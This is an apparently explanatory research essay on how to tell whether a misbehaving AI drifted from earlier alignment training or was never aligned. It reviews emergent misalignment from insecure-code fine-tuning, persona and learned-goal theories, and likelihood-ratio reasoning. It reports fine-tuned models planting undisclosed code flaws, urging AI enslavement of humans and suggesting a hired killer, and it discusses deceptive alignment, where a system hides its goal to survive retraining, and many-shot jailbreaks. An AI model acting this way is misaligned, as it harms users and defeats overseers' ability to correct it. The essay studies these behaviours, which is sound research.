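# Telling misalignment that follows alignment training from goal pursuit by systems that were never aligned

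## The two kinds of system and what a diagnostic sign must do

An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour, or the goal it pursues, conflicts with human values or with what its developers intended. Some language models became helpful and harmless through training, then partly lost those traits when they were trained further. Other systems never had those traits because nobody tried to teach them human values. Someone who finds a misbehaving system without its training records may want to know which kind it is, because the answer could affect the remedy. Retraining can only revive good dispositions that the system once had.

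### How training shapes a language model

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network text from web pages, books and code, and adjust its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word-sized piece of text. This involves billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The objective is the same whether a passage is kind or cruel, and whoever is speaking. A model that has gone through only this phase is called a pretrained model. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that such a model may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in its data.

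Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues next-token training on curated dialogues where an assistant answers a user well. These dialogues contain far less text than the pretraining data. Šekrst gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion. Fine-tuning also refers more generally to any further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, so the same technique can instil good conduct or undo it.

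In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output without an example answer to copy. It receives a reward or a penalty, and the training algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score highly with that network. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to agents that have never processed any text, such as a program that starts with random behaviour and learns to play a video game from the score.

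A model's aligned prior is the set of helpful and harmless dispositions it has from alignment training, before later training changes it. Drift is a move away from an aligned prior caused by later training. Calling a change drift does not imply that the model intended it.

### Drift in the insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case of drift, which the team first described in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through full post-training, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary programming help, and the answer consists only of code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of the held-out tasks.

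The fine-tuned model also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hired killer to a user who was tired of her husband. On the main set of eight selected open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out answers that made no sense. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

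Control models fine-tuned on matched tasks with secure answers showed no comparable misalignment, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests accepted them but showed no broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most such requests. This kind of drift is therefore different from a loss of refusals.

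The headline 20% rate of emergent misalignment describes one model under one test. The rate rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, with the effect concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies ask a model from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, and that rates shift with the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Its benchmark uses 3,202 test items across eight kinds of misbehaviour. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' misalignment rates stayed near zero. The effect therefore persists under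 stricter measurement. Models with the same overall rate could also differ a good deal in which misbehaviours they showed.

### Systems without an aligned prior

A never-aligned system is one that nobody trained towards human values. Pretrained models are the never-aligned systems most similar to the drifted assistant. Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning are less similar. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one such agent, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The mouse later ran to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, but it had no earlier good behaviour to depart from.

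The label "never aligned" is partly a matter of degree for pretrained models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several pretrained models 500 mathematics questions with no dialogue formatting and recorded how often each one answered instead of continuing the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, as a chat assistant would. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "nearly pure". They suspect that the Qwen developers had put question-and-answer text into pretraining. The test measured the form of the responses and did not directly measure values, but text written by or for assistants can convey an assistant's manners as well as its format.

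Models can encounter assistant transcripts and instructions before post-training. The corpus behind Pythia, an older family of open models, predates the spread of assistant transcripts, but Šekrst notes that the corpus of the newer OLMo 2 contains them. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes as often including instruction-formatted data. Developers can also deliberately begin alignment during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI showed substantially lower misalignment before harmful fine-tuning, though they too became misaligned after it.

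Helpful-only models fall between the two kinds. Developers train them to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by removing safety-relevant queries and refusals from the post-training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query. Before any harmful fine-tuning, it scored 7% misaligned on 44 test questions, under a stricter judge than the original experiment used. The misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The model therefore had most of an assistant's habits but lacked one part of alignment training. Other helpful-only models may keep some of that part, as the helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini still refused requests in some domains.

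Harmful fine-tuning could also make a once-aligned model behave like one that was never aligned. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the effects of earlier training. If harmful fine-tuning only erased the alignment training, the drifted model would be a pretrained model again, and no behavioural test could tell the two apart. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by comparing the harmlessness scores of Qwen models fine-tuned on narrow bad data with those of the pretrained model, question by question. All seven fine-tuned models differed significantly from the pretrained one on 320 questions about harmful matters, and three out of five did on 1,414 everyday questions.

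The scores still correlated across questions, at about 0.3 on average, or roughly 9% of shared variance. Some of that may only mean that certain questions tend to produce bad answers from any model. Forgetting may well be part of drift, but on these figures it does not explain all of it, so a diagnostic test is still possible.

### Measuring the strength of a sign

A diagnostic sign is an observation that is more probable under one training history than under the other. Its strength is the likelihood ratio:

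likelihood ratio = P(sign | drifted) ÷ P(sign | never aligned)

Here P(sign | drifted) is the probability of seeing the sign in a system that has drifted. An observer uses whatever else is known about the system to set starting odds that it has drifted, then multiplies those odds by the ratio once the sign appears. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of drifted systems and 60% of never-aligned systems give inconsistent answers. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. Someone who began at even odds and then saw inconsistent answers would move to odds of 1.33 to 1 in favor of drift, a probability of 57%. If only 10% of never-aligned systems gave inconsistent answers, the ratio would be 8 and the probability 89%. The rate among drifted systems is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the sign being rarer among never-aligned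 systems.

This is why an experiment on drifted models alone cannot establish that a behaviour is a sign of drift. Suppose 80% of drifted systems show some behaviour, nobody has tested never-aligned ones, and a system is equally likely to be either kind. The probability that a system showing the behaviour has drifted could then be anything from 44%, if every never-aligned system shows it too, to nearly 100%, if almost none does. At 44%, the behaviour would be slight evidence against drift, because the probability started at 50%.

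The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the invented example, consistent answers would lower the probability of drift from 50% to 33% if the comparison rate is 60%, and to 18% if it is 10%. The starting odds matter just as much. If only one misbehaving system in ten had drifted, even the sign with a ratio of 8 would raise the probability only to 47%.

Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent within each group. Two independent signs with a ratio of 1.33 each would take the observer from even odds to 64%. If both came from the same underlying variability, such as inconsistent answers to repeated questions and to reworded ones, the second might add nothing, leaving the figure at 57%.

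Such a calculation needs the percentage of systems that show a sign, but published rates are mostly percentages of answers. The 20% in the insecure-code experiment is the share of GPT-4o's answers that the judge marked as misaligned after fine-tuning. Evans accordingly describes the model as sometimes aligned and sometimes misaligned in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the experiment. To get a likelihood ratio, researchers would have to set a test and a threshold, such as at least one misaligned answer in twenty attempts, and apply them to many systems of each history. One model's result can't be assumed to hold for all drifted models, since a survey of twelve models found the consistent effect in two.

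### History and type of system

Comparing two systems can mislead if they differ in more than their history of alignment. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o started from an aligned model, while the maze mouse was never aligned. But GPT-4o has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, can use language, and is far more capable across a far wider range of tasks. Any of these differences could explain a difference in their misbehaviour. The mouse may run steadily to its corner because no earlier values interfere, or because it learned one task with one target and can do very little else. A questionnaire about values would separate the two perfectly because the mouse cannot read, so the result would reveal nothing about their history.

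Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment, which they describe as diffuse and not directed at a goal, from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Both descriptions may be sound, but because of the confound they do not establish that diffuse misbehaviour is a sign of lost alignment. Familiar demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation use small game-playing agents, and a never-aligned language model might misbehave just as diffusely as one that has lost its alignment.

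The cleanest design fine-tunes an aligned model and its pretrained counterpart on the same harmful data, with a harmless version of the data as a control for each. The two models then share their architecture, pretraining text and harmful examples, but differ in post-training. Betley and colleagues ran this comparison with the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and its post-trained Instruct version, and both became misaligned after training on insecure code.

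Even this pair is not a perfectly clean comparison. According to Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, the pretraining data included text generated by an earlier Qwen model, as well as the pretraining corpus of Qwen2.5-Math, which Liu and colleagues say contains question-and-answer pairs from a chat model. The pretrained model may therefore have picked up some assistant habits already. The developers also discarded most instruction examples without code when they built the Instruct version, so its aligned prior may be weaker than that of a general assistant such as GPT-4o. Both facts reduce the contrast between the two models, so a failure to find a difference between them is weaker evidence that alignment history leaves no trace. The design also tests only what an aligned prior changes when both models receive the same harmful training, not how a never-aligned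 system misbehaves when its goals come from its original training.

Studies of this kind use the term "base model" in two senses. Betley and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* use it for a pretrained model without any additional fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues measure changes "from base to fine-tuned models", where the base is the instruction-tuned model before the harmful fine-tuning. A low misalignment score for a "base model" therefore describes a never-aligned system in the first sense and an aligned one in the second. To avoid the ambiguity, a system trained only to predict text can be called a "pretrained model", and whatever model an experiment fine-tunes, aligned or not, can be called the "starting model".

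## What theories of learned personas and learned goals predict

Few published experiments compare how often a sign appears across many systems that drifted after alignment training and many that were never aligned, so judging which signs drift should produce depends partly on theory. According to one theory, a language model plays a character, and harmful training changes that character. According to another, training builds a goal into the network, and the system pursues that goal with whatever skills it has. Both theories concern the mechanism behind misbehaviour, and inferring a system's history from that mechanism takes a further step.

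### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the character theory in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to earlier writers. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They use "persona" to mean a character that a language model can simulate. A model continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job will predict the text better if it keeps track of what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining on billions of such passages therefore teaches a model many characters, including real people, fictional villains and the AI systems in novels and news reports.

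Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. In the formal statement of the persona selection model, a pretrained model already contains a probability distribution over what this Assistant might be like, including helpful, rude and manipulative versions. Each training example pairs a prompt with a response and works as evidence, shifting probability toward characters who would plausibly give that response and away from those who wouldn't. Post-training still leaves a distribution, so chance and the content of the conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run.

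An example with invented numbers shows how this could explain emergent misalignment. Suppose a model starts with the weights in the second column below and then trains on two answers that contain security flaws nobody asked for.

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 1% | 18% | under 1% |
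| Careless programmer | 6% | 25% | 30% | 16% |
| Malicious programmer | 2% | 90% | 36% | 70% |
| Sarcastic joker | 2% | 40% | 16% | 14% |

The next column shows each starting weight multiplied by the chance of the flaw, then rescaled so that the weights total 100%. The malicious character gains the most weight, and it also gives harmful answers on topics other than code. If the user had asked for insecure code, all four characters would write it about equally often, so the weights would barely change. This fits the finding that models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code did not become broadly misaligned.

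The arithmetic can't be taken literally, though. Six thousand independent examples would put almost all the probability on one character, yet the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time. Either that character answers most questions harmlessly, or fine-tuning only loosely resembles this kind of updating. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence, is somewhat too strong for the data.

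The theory can also be fitted to results after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless rather than malicious people. If the careless programmer had started at 40% and the careful helper at 56%, the careless programmer would have 76% of the weight after one example, and a persona theorist could have explained an absence of emergent misalignment just as easily. This is less of a problem for another result that Marks and colleagues cite. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Few present-day writers use those names, so the evidence points much more clearly to one kind of character.

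### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's agency. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. At one extreme, the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holds that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them, so it could stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation. At the other extreme, the "operating system" view treats the network as a neutral simulation engine. Any goals then belong to the simulated characters, much as people's goals do not belong to the laws of physics.

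An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple learned mechanism that selects which character the model runs. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user even though no character lies, so a search for a dishonest persona would find none.

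The evidence on whether a network has steady goals of its own is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without any dialogue formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook, as a pretrained model might. This counts somewhat against such goals. In another experiment, they wrote a message in the user's voice promising one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. One was a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and the other was harmful. Asked to continue the user's message, the model made the coin land on the side of the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The bias held across many variants of the test, while the pretrained version of the model stayed near 50%.

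Post-training had therefore changed text that the Assistant was not writing. On the shoggoth view, this could reflect a preference of the network itself, while on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. In a shorter summary, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they are the whole explanation or will remain a good one.

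### Goals that arise in training

The rival theory starts from the possibility that a trained network runs a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search, although the person who designed it was one. Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that perform well. If the network it finds is itself an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

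Developers specify the training objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, the agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate competently to the red objects. This explanation involves no human character. Marks and colleagues accept that such agency exists, since networks that began with random weights have reached superhuman play in chess and Go without learning from any human games.

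Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that varied tasks favour internal search. Suppose an environment contains N situations that each require a different policy, and training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of search itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the remainder over all N situations. The network can aim its own search entirely at the situation it faces, so each situation receives:

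(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks and a larger x becomes worthwhile. If we suppose that P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best x is N ÷ 2. For 10 situations, the network's own search supplies 5 of 102.5 bits, or about 5%. For 40 situations, it supplies 20 of 35 bits, or about 57%. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications. In 2019, they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

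*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) extends the argument to language models trained with pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and does not require an explicit search procedure. Under its definition, a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. Such a goal can go wrong when raters repeatedly make the same mistake, such as rewarding persuasive falsehoods so often that being convincing brings more reward than being truthful. A goal can also form around something that merely accompanies reward in many tasks, such as acquiring resources. The paper presents this as conjecture about future systems, though it cites experiments in which networks learned elements of planning without a built-in planner.

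### The claim of a difference in kind

In *Nature*, Betley and colleagues distinguish diffuse emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation, which puts their result outside the theory of learned goals. They suggest that it is a "qualitatively different failure mode", partly because the bad answers range from medical advice to politics, and partly because work has traced the effect to internal features linked to personas. If fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens one feature for toxic characters, and that feature then becomes active on unrelated questions, a model could misbehave in many areas without any common aim.

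The controls in the emergent misalignment experiments separate it from a loss of refusals, but no comparable experiment shows that it differs from goal misgeneralisation. The main test also collects single answers to open-ended questions, which give a model little opportunity to pursue a goal over many steps, so even a system with a fixed aim could look diffuse. A model acting out a persona could still have a goal, because characters in stories often scheme towards one end for years. On present evidence, "diffuse" is a better description of how these models behaved in these tests than of the mechanism behind their behaviour.

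### What each theory predicts for the five signs

The persona theory predicts that behaviour will vary between attempts as long as the training data fit several characters. Unexplained security flaws, for example, fit a malicious character, a saboteur and a sarcastic one, and each would answer an ordinary question differently. More one-sided training data should reduce the variation. A system with a learned goal should instead take different actions that keep serving the same outcome, as when an agent takes a new route to the same red object. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that uses internal search has a coherent objective, but they add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Lack of skill also makes the prediction less clear. Ngo and colleagues separate goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, in which a system acts incompetently in new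 conditions.

Persona theories can also explain stray contradictions. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, denied it at the start of its answer and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network failed to reconcile two conflicting traits while simulating what should have been a coherent character. If so, inconsistency is a weaker test, because a mixture of personas can look the same as a single persona simulated badly.

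If a model's self-description and conduct come from the same simulated character, they should roughly match. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so when told to be Pangolin, despite never training on examples of this. What a model has learned about a character can therefore shape how it acts as that character. The match may be inexact because characters can lie and fiction supplies stock answers, such as the secret wish to make paperclips that Claude Opus 4 once professed. A learned goal, by contrast, need not affect what a system says about itself. In what Ngo and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training to protect its goal from change, and its self-description would look as aligned as the rest of its behavior.

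Both theories also predict that behavior depends on context, but they differ on which parts of the context matter. A simulated character should change with cues about who is speaking, such as an assigned role or the tone of earlier messages. In Marks and colleagues' explanation of many-shot jailbreaks, a prompt filled with examples of the Assistant complying provides overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everyone. A system with a learned goal should respond to facts that affect the goal, such as a new opportunity or a lapse in supervision, but changing only its name should make little difference.

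The persona theory predicts that when a model misbehaves, its network reuses features learned in pretraining that also respond to villains and swindlers in ordinary text. The goal theory predicts that the network represents outcomes and plans for reaching them. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so internal evidence should in principle be the most direct. But they concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser to look for.

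Retraining on a few good examples should restore good conduct widely if the examples count as evidence for a character that the model can still simulate. A learned goal may survive retraining that never exposes it. For example, teaching the red-seeking agent to run faster through mazes with red doors would not remove its attraction to red. Mazes with blue doors would expose the problem, so learned goals don't always resist retraining. A deceptively aligned system, however, would pass the new training too and return to its goal later.

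| Sign | If a persona drives misbehaviour | If a learned goal drives it | Why this may not reveal the training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answers vary unless training has singled out one character | Different actions lead towards the same outcome | Pretrained models can vary too, and one character can have a steady aim |
| Self-description | Roughly matches conduct | Need not match, and may conceal the goal | A pretrained model can describe any character its prompt suggests |
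| Role and context | Conduct shifts with cues about who is speaking | Conduct shifts with opportunity and supervision | Training on human text is enough to teach role changes |
| Internal activations | Features for character traits, reused from pretraining | Representations of outcomes and plans | Trait features can precede any alignment training |
| Retraining | A few good examples have broad effects | Visible conduct improves, but the goal may survive | Pretrained models can simulate good characters too |

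### From mechanism to history

The second and third columns of the table do not correspond exactly to drifted and never-aligned systems. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o is a drifted system that fits the second column, and the maze mouse is a never-aligned system that fits the third. But a pretrained model, which was never aligned, should fit the second column. It learned to simulate characters, so changing its role should change its behaviour at least as much as it would change an assistant's. Emergent misalignment does not require earlier alignment either, since the pretrained Qwen model also developed it.

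The likelihood ratio can depend heavily on which never-aligned systems are in the comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of persona-driven systems and 10% of goal-driven systems show strong role dependence, and that personas drive 90% of drifted systems. Then 82% of drifted systems show strong role dependence. If the never-aligned systems are mostly game-playing agents, and personas drive only 10% of them, 18% show it and the ratio is about 4.6. If they are mostly pretrained language models, and personas drive 90% of them, the ratio falls to 1. Role dependence would then be good evidence that a system learned from human text, but no evidence that anyone had aligned it.

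A persona theorist could reply that post-training concentrates the distribution of personas on one Assistant, which becomes the aligned model's default. A drifted model should then tend to fall back into that character when a dialogue gives no other cue, whereas a pretrained model has no particular character to return to. This prediction is more specific than role dependence in general. The coin experiment suggests a possible test, because the bias appeared in the post-trained model and not in its pretrained counterpart. Marks and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a drifted model, so it is unknown whether the bias would survive harmful fine-tuning. If such fine-tuning merely erodes the alignment training, the default may disappear too.

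The scheme also fails in the other direction, since a learned goal can arise in a model that was once aligned. The systems that Ngo and colleagues worry about have all been trained with human feedback, and may hold both aligned and misaligned goals. Suppose a developer further trains a well-behaved assistant on tasks where deceiving the user earns reward. If the assistant then consistently pursues reward in new settings, it will look goal-directed, although its history makes it a case of drift.

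In language models, the two mechanisms may not be separate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting human behaviour may require a process similar to human judgement, including motives, and that a network able to reason about people's goals could reuse the same machinery to pursue its own. Marks and colleagues also expect such reuse, but think it would produce goals that belong to a character. Evidence of planning inside a language model would therefore favour neither theory until researchers established whether the plan belonged to the network itself or to a character.

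### Personas under heavier reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why personas might continue to explain most behaviour. The first is that post-training may mainly bring out abilities learned in pretraining, in which case little new agency would form. The evidence they cite for this is mixed. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch. The second reason is that reusing an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This argument is weaker when no human character fits the task, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings.

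*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It assumes that the persona theory is roughly true today. In its example, a robot running on Claude wants to make coffee, and a baby is in the way. A kind persona makes the model unlikely to propose kicking the baby aside, and unlikely to choose that plan if it does come up. Reinforcement learning makes the model better at proposing and selecting plans by rewarding whatever solves the task. Pretraining data contains no kind superintelligence, so the model would at some point have to extrapolate beyond every character it knows, and the essay's author doubts that the result would keep human values.

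A reader replied to the essay that traits reinforced throughout post-training should mostly persist, because a model never has to suddenly start imitating a different being. The reader also worried about characters that only perform virtue and might turn on people once they had power, but thought such characters would have been misaligned all along. Marks and colleagues report no intuitive sense that the persona theory predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training. This is an informal impression from the theory's proponents, who consider it plausible both that the theory will hold and that it will become much less useful.

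The answer affects how long the signs in the table remain usable. If heavier reinforcement learning gives once-aligned models goals that no persona explains, their misbehaviour will come to resemble that of agents trained from scratch, and observers who rely on persona-like signs will mistake these models for systems that were never aligned.

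## Training experiments with and without prior alignment

Emergent misalignment would be good evidence that a model had lost its earlier alignment if it appeared only in models that had been aligned. Betley and colleagues tested this with the two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and OpenAI ran a related comparison of models with and without safety training.

### The two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model and its Instruct version on the 6,000 insecure-code tasks, and fine-tuned other copies on the same prompts with secure answers. They repeated the training to get five models from the pretrained version and six from the Instruct version. The repeats show how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much pretrained models differ from each other, because all five pretrained copies come from one network.

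The usual questions did not work because the pretrained model, after fine-tuning on either dataset, answered everything with code, even questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues therefore placed each question inside a task about a web application built with Flask, a Python toolkit, so that code was a natural way to answer.

When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a model trained on insecure code might list harmless policies along with a command that deletes a computer's files. The GPT-4o judge usually rated such an answer both coherent and misaligned, although the command only reflected the model's training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues raised the minimum text coherence from 50 to 95 out of 100 to filter these answers out. They then read the remaining misaligned answers and confirmed that most contained something objectionable besides the flawed code.

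Under these conditions, the pretrained models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, far more often than the pretrained models trained on secure code and also more often than the Instruct models trained on the same insecure code. On several questions, such as how to make money quickly, their bad answers resembled those of the Instruct models. A model therefore doesn't need alignment training to develop emergent misalignment, and seeing it in an unknown system is no evidence that the system was once aligned. If the higher rate in pretrained models proved general, emergent misalignment would even be slight evidence that the system was never aligned.

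Betley and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers because insecure code is hard to distinguish from misalignment in this setting. Their example is a web-page script that pops up the message "join my cult", which is both a security flaw and a sinister invitation. Comparing against the secure-code control doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because a model trained on secure code should rarely write unsafe scripts. Part of the gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models could therefore come from a habit of writing insecure code, since the test invites code. The same habit could explain part of the gap between the pretrained and Instruct models if the pretrained model learned it more thoroughly.

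One referee goes further in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, objecting that the Flask setting "seems very in-distribution", meaning too close to the training data, and can't support a claim of emergent misalignment. Other results give this objection some support. Asking for answers in Python format raised the misalignment rate of every insecure-code model that Betley and colleagues tried, including some that had seemed unaffected. The Qwen Instruct models also did worse with the Flask wrapper than without it.

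Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of closeness directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they used the model's internal activations before harmful training to measure how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07. All the models had already been through post-training, so nobody has applied the measure to a pretrained one. If the Flask questions lie closer to the insecure-code data for pretrained Qwen than for Instruct Qwen, that alone could explain why the pretrained models scored worse.

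The objection weakens the ranking of the two versions more than the main finding. The secure-code models did much better on the same Flask questions, and the manual check found misalignment beyond the code in most of the answers counted as misaligned. A conference poster by Evans and his co-authors reports that pretrained models gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after secure code. The poster does not identify the model or the question format, so these figures can't supply the missing rates for the Flask test.

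The poster's main comparison is between speaker labels in the training dialogues. The insecure-code rate fell from 58.2% when the speakers were "User" and "Assistant" to 5.6% when they were "User_1" and "User_2", where the secure-code rate was 1.6%. Most of the effect in these never-aligned models therefore depended on the word "Assistant" or the dialogue format that goes with it.

This fits the persona theory. A security flaw from one anonymous user talking to another suggests ordinary carelessness, whereas the same flaw from an assistant is more surprising and may suggest malice. A less convenient explanation is that the pretraining data contained enough chatbot transcripts to give the model a weak prior toward aligned behavior under the assistant label. Repeating the comparison on a model pretrained before such transcripts became common would help distinguish the two explanations.

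The pretrained and Instruct models may also become misaligned at different points in training, so a single comparison at the end could make a difference in pace look like a difference in susceptibility. Betley and colleagues tested the Instruct models every ten training steps and found that the insecure-code and secure-code copies began to diverge after about 40 steps, but they describe no such step-by-step results for the pretrained models. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

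### Helpful-only models

Helpful-only models allow a narrower comparison. Wang and colleagues gave the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o the same supervised fine-tuning. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions and, for each question, a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They also trained on secure and insecure code.

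The helpful-only model had a misalignment score of 7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, to a similar degree as the safety-trained model and in a nearly identical pattern. Fine-tuning on correct answers left its score about the same or lowered it. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training made no meaningful difference to emergent misalignment under supervised fine-tuning.

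In their *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues summarise the same research differently, writing that Wang and colleagues found stronger misalignment in helpful-only models than in safety-trained ones. This is true of o3-mini (an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers) after reinforcement learning, but not of GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's own summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), also attributes the stronger effect to o3-mini.

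In the o3-mini experiment, an automated grader rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or cars. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from its own outputs. A model that rarely writes malicious answers is rarely rewarded for them, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains both versions to imitate the same bad answers, however unlikely either was to write them.

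On this explanation, an aligned prior slows the move towards misalignment when a model has to discover bad behaviour for itself. The contrast was imperfect because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some requests. For each model, Wang and colleagues also used the latest checkpoint that stayed below fixed limits on incoherence, so the models may have had different amounts of training.

More surprisingly, fine-tuning helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless answers written by people raised its misalignment to as much as three times the starting level, while its answers stayed coherent. The bad answers were limited to the few areas where the model already had problems. The ordinary GPT-4o became misaligned on human-written data only when its answers also became incoherent. Harmless fine-tuning might therefore expose gaps in a model's earlier alignment, but Wang and colleagues don't know whether the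 pattern is specific to this model.

The helpful-only models show that emergent misalignment doesn't require training in refusal. The *Nature* referee asked for a more gradual version of this test, varying the amount of safety training to see how well the insecure-code method still worked. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar test on four models that differed in their pretraining text about AI. Each of three harmful datasets made all four models misaligned.

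### Erosion and lowered inhibitions

On a competing account, harmful fine-tuning teaches a model little new and mainly removes what post-training added, so the bad answers come from the pretrained model underneath. The *Nature* referee suspected this, writing that the method seemed to be undoing reinforcement learning from human feedback. If this fully explained the bad answers, a misaligned model's behaviour could not reveal whether it had once been aligned.

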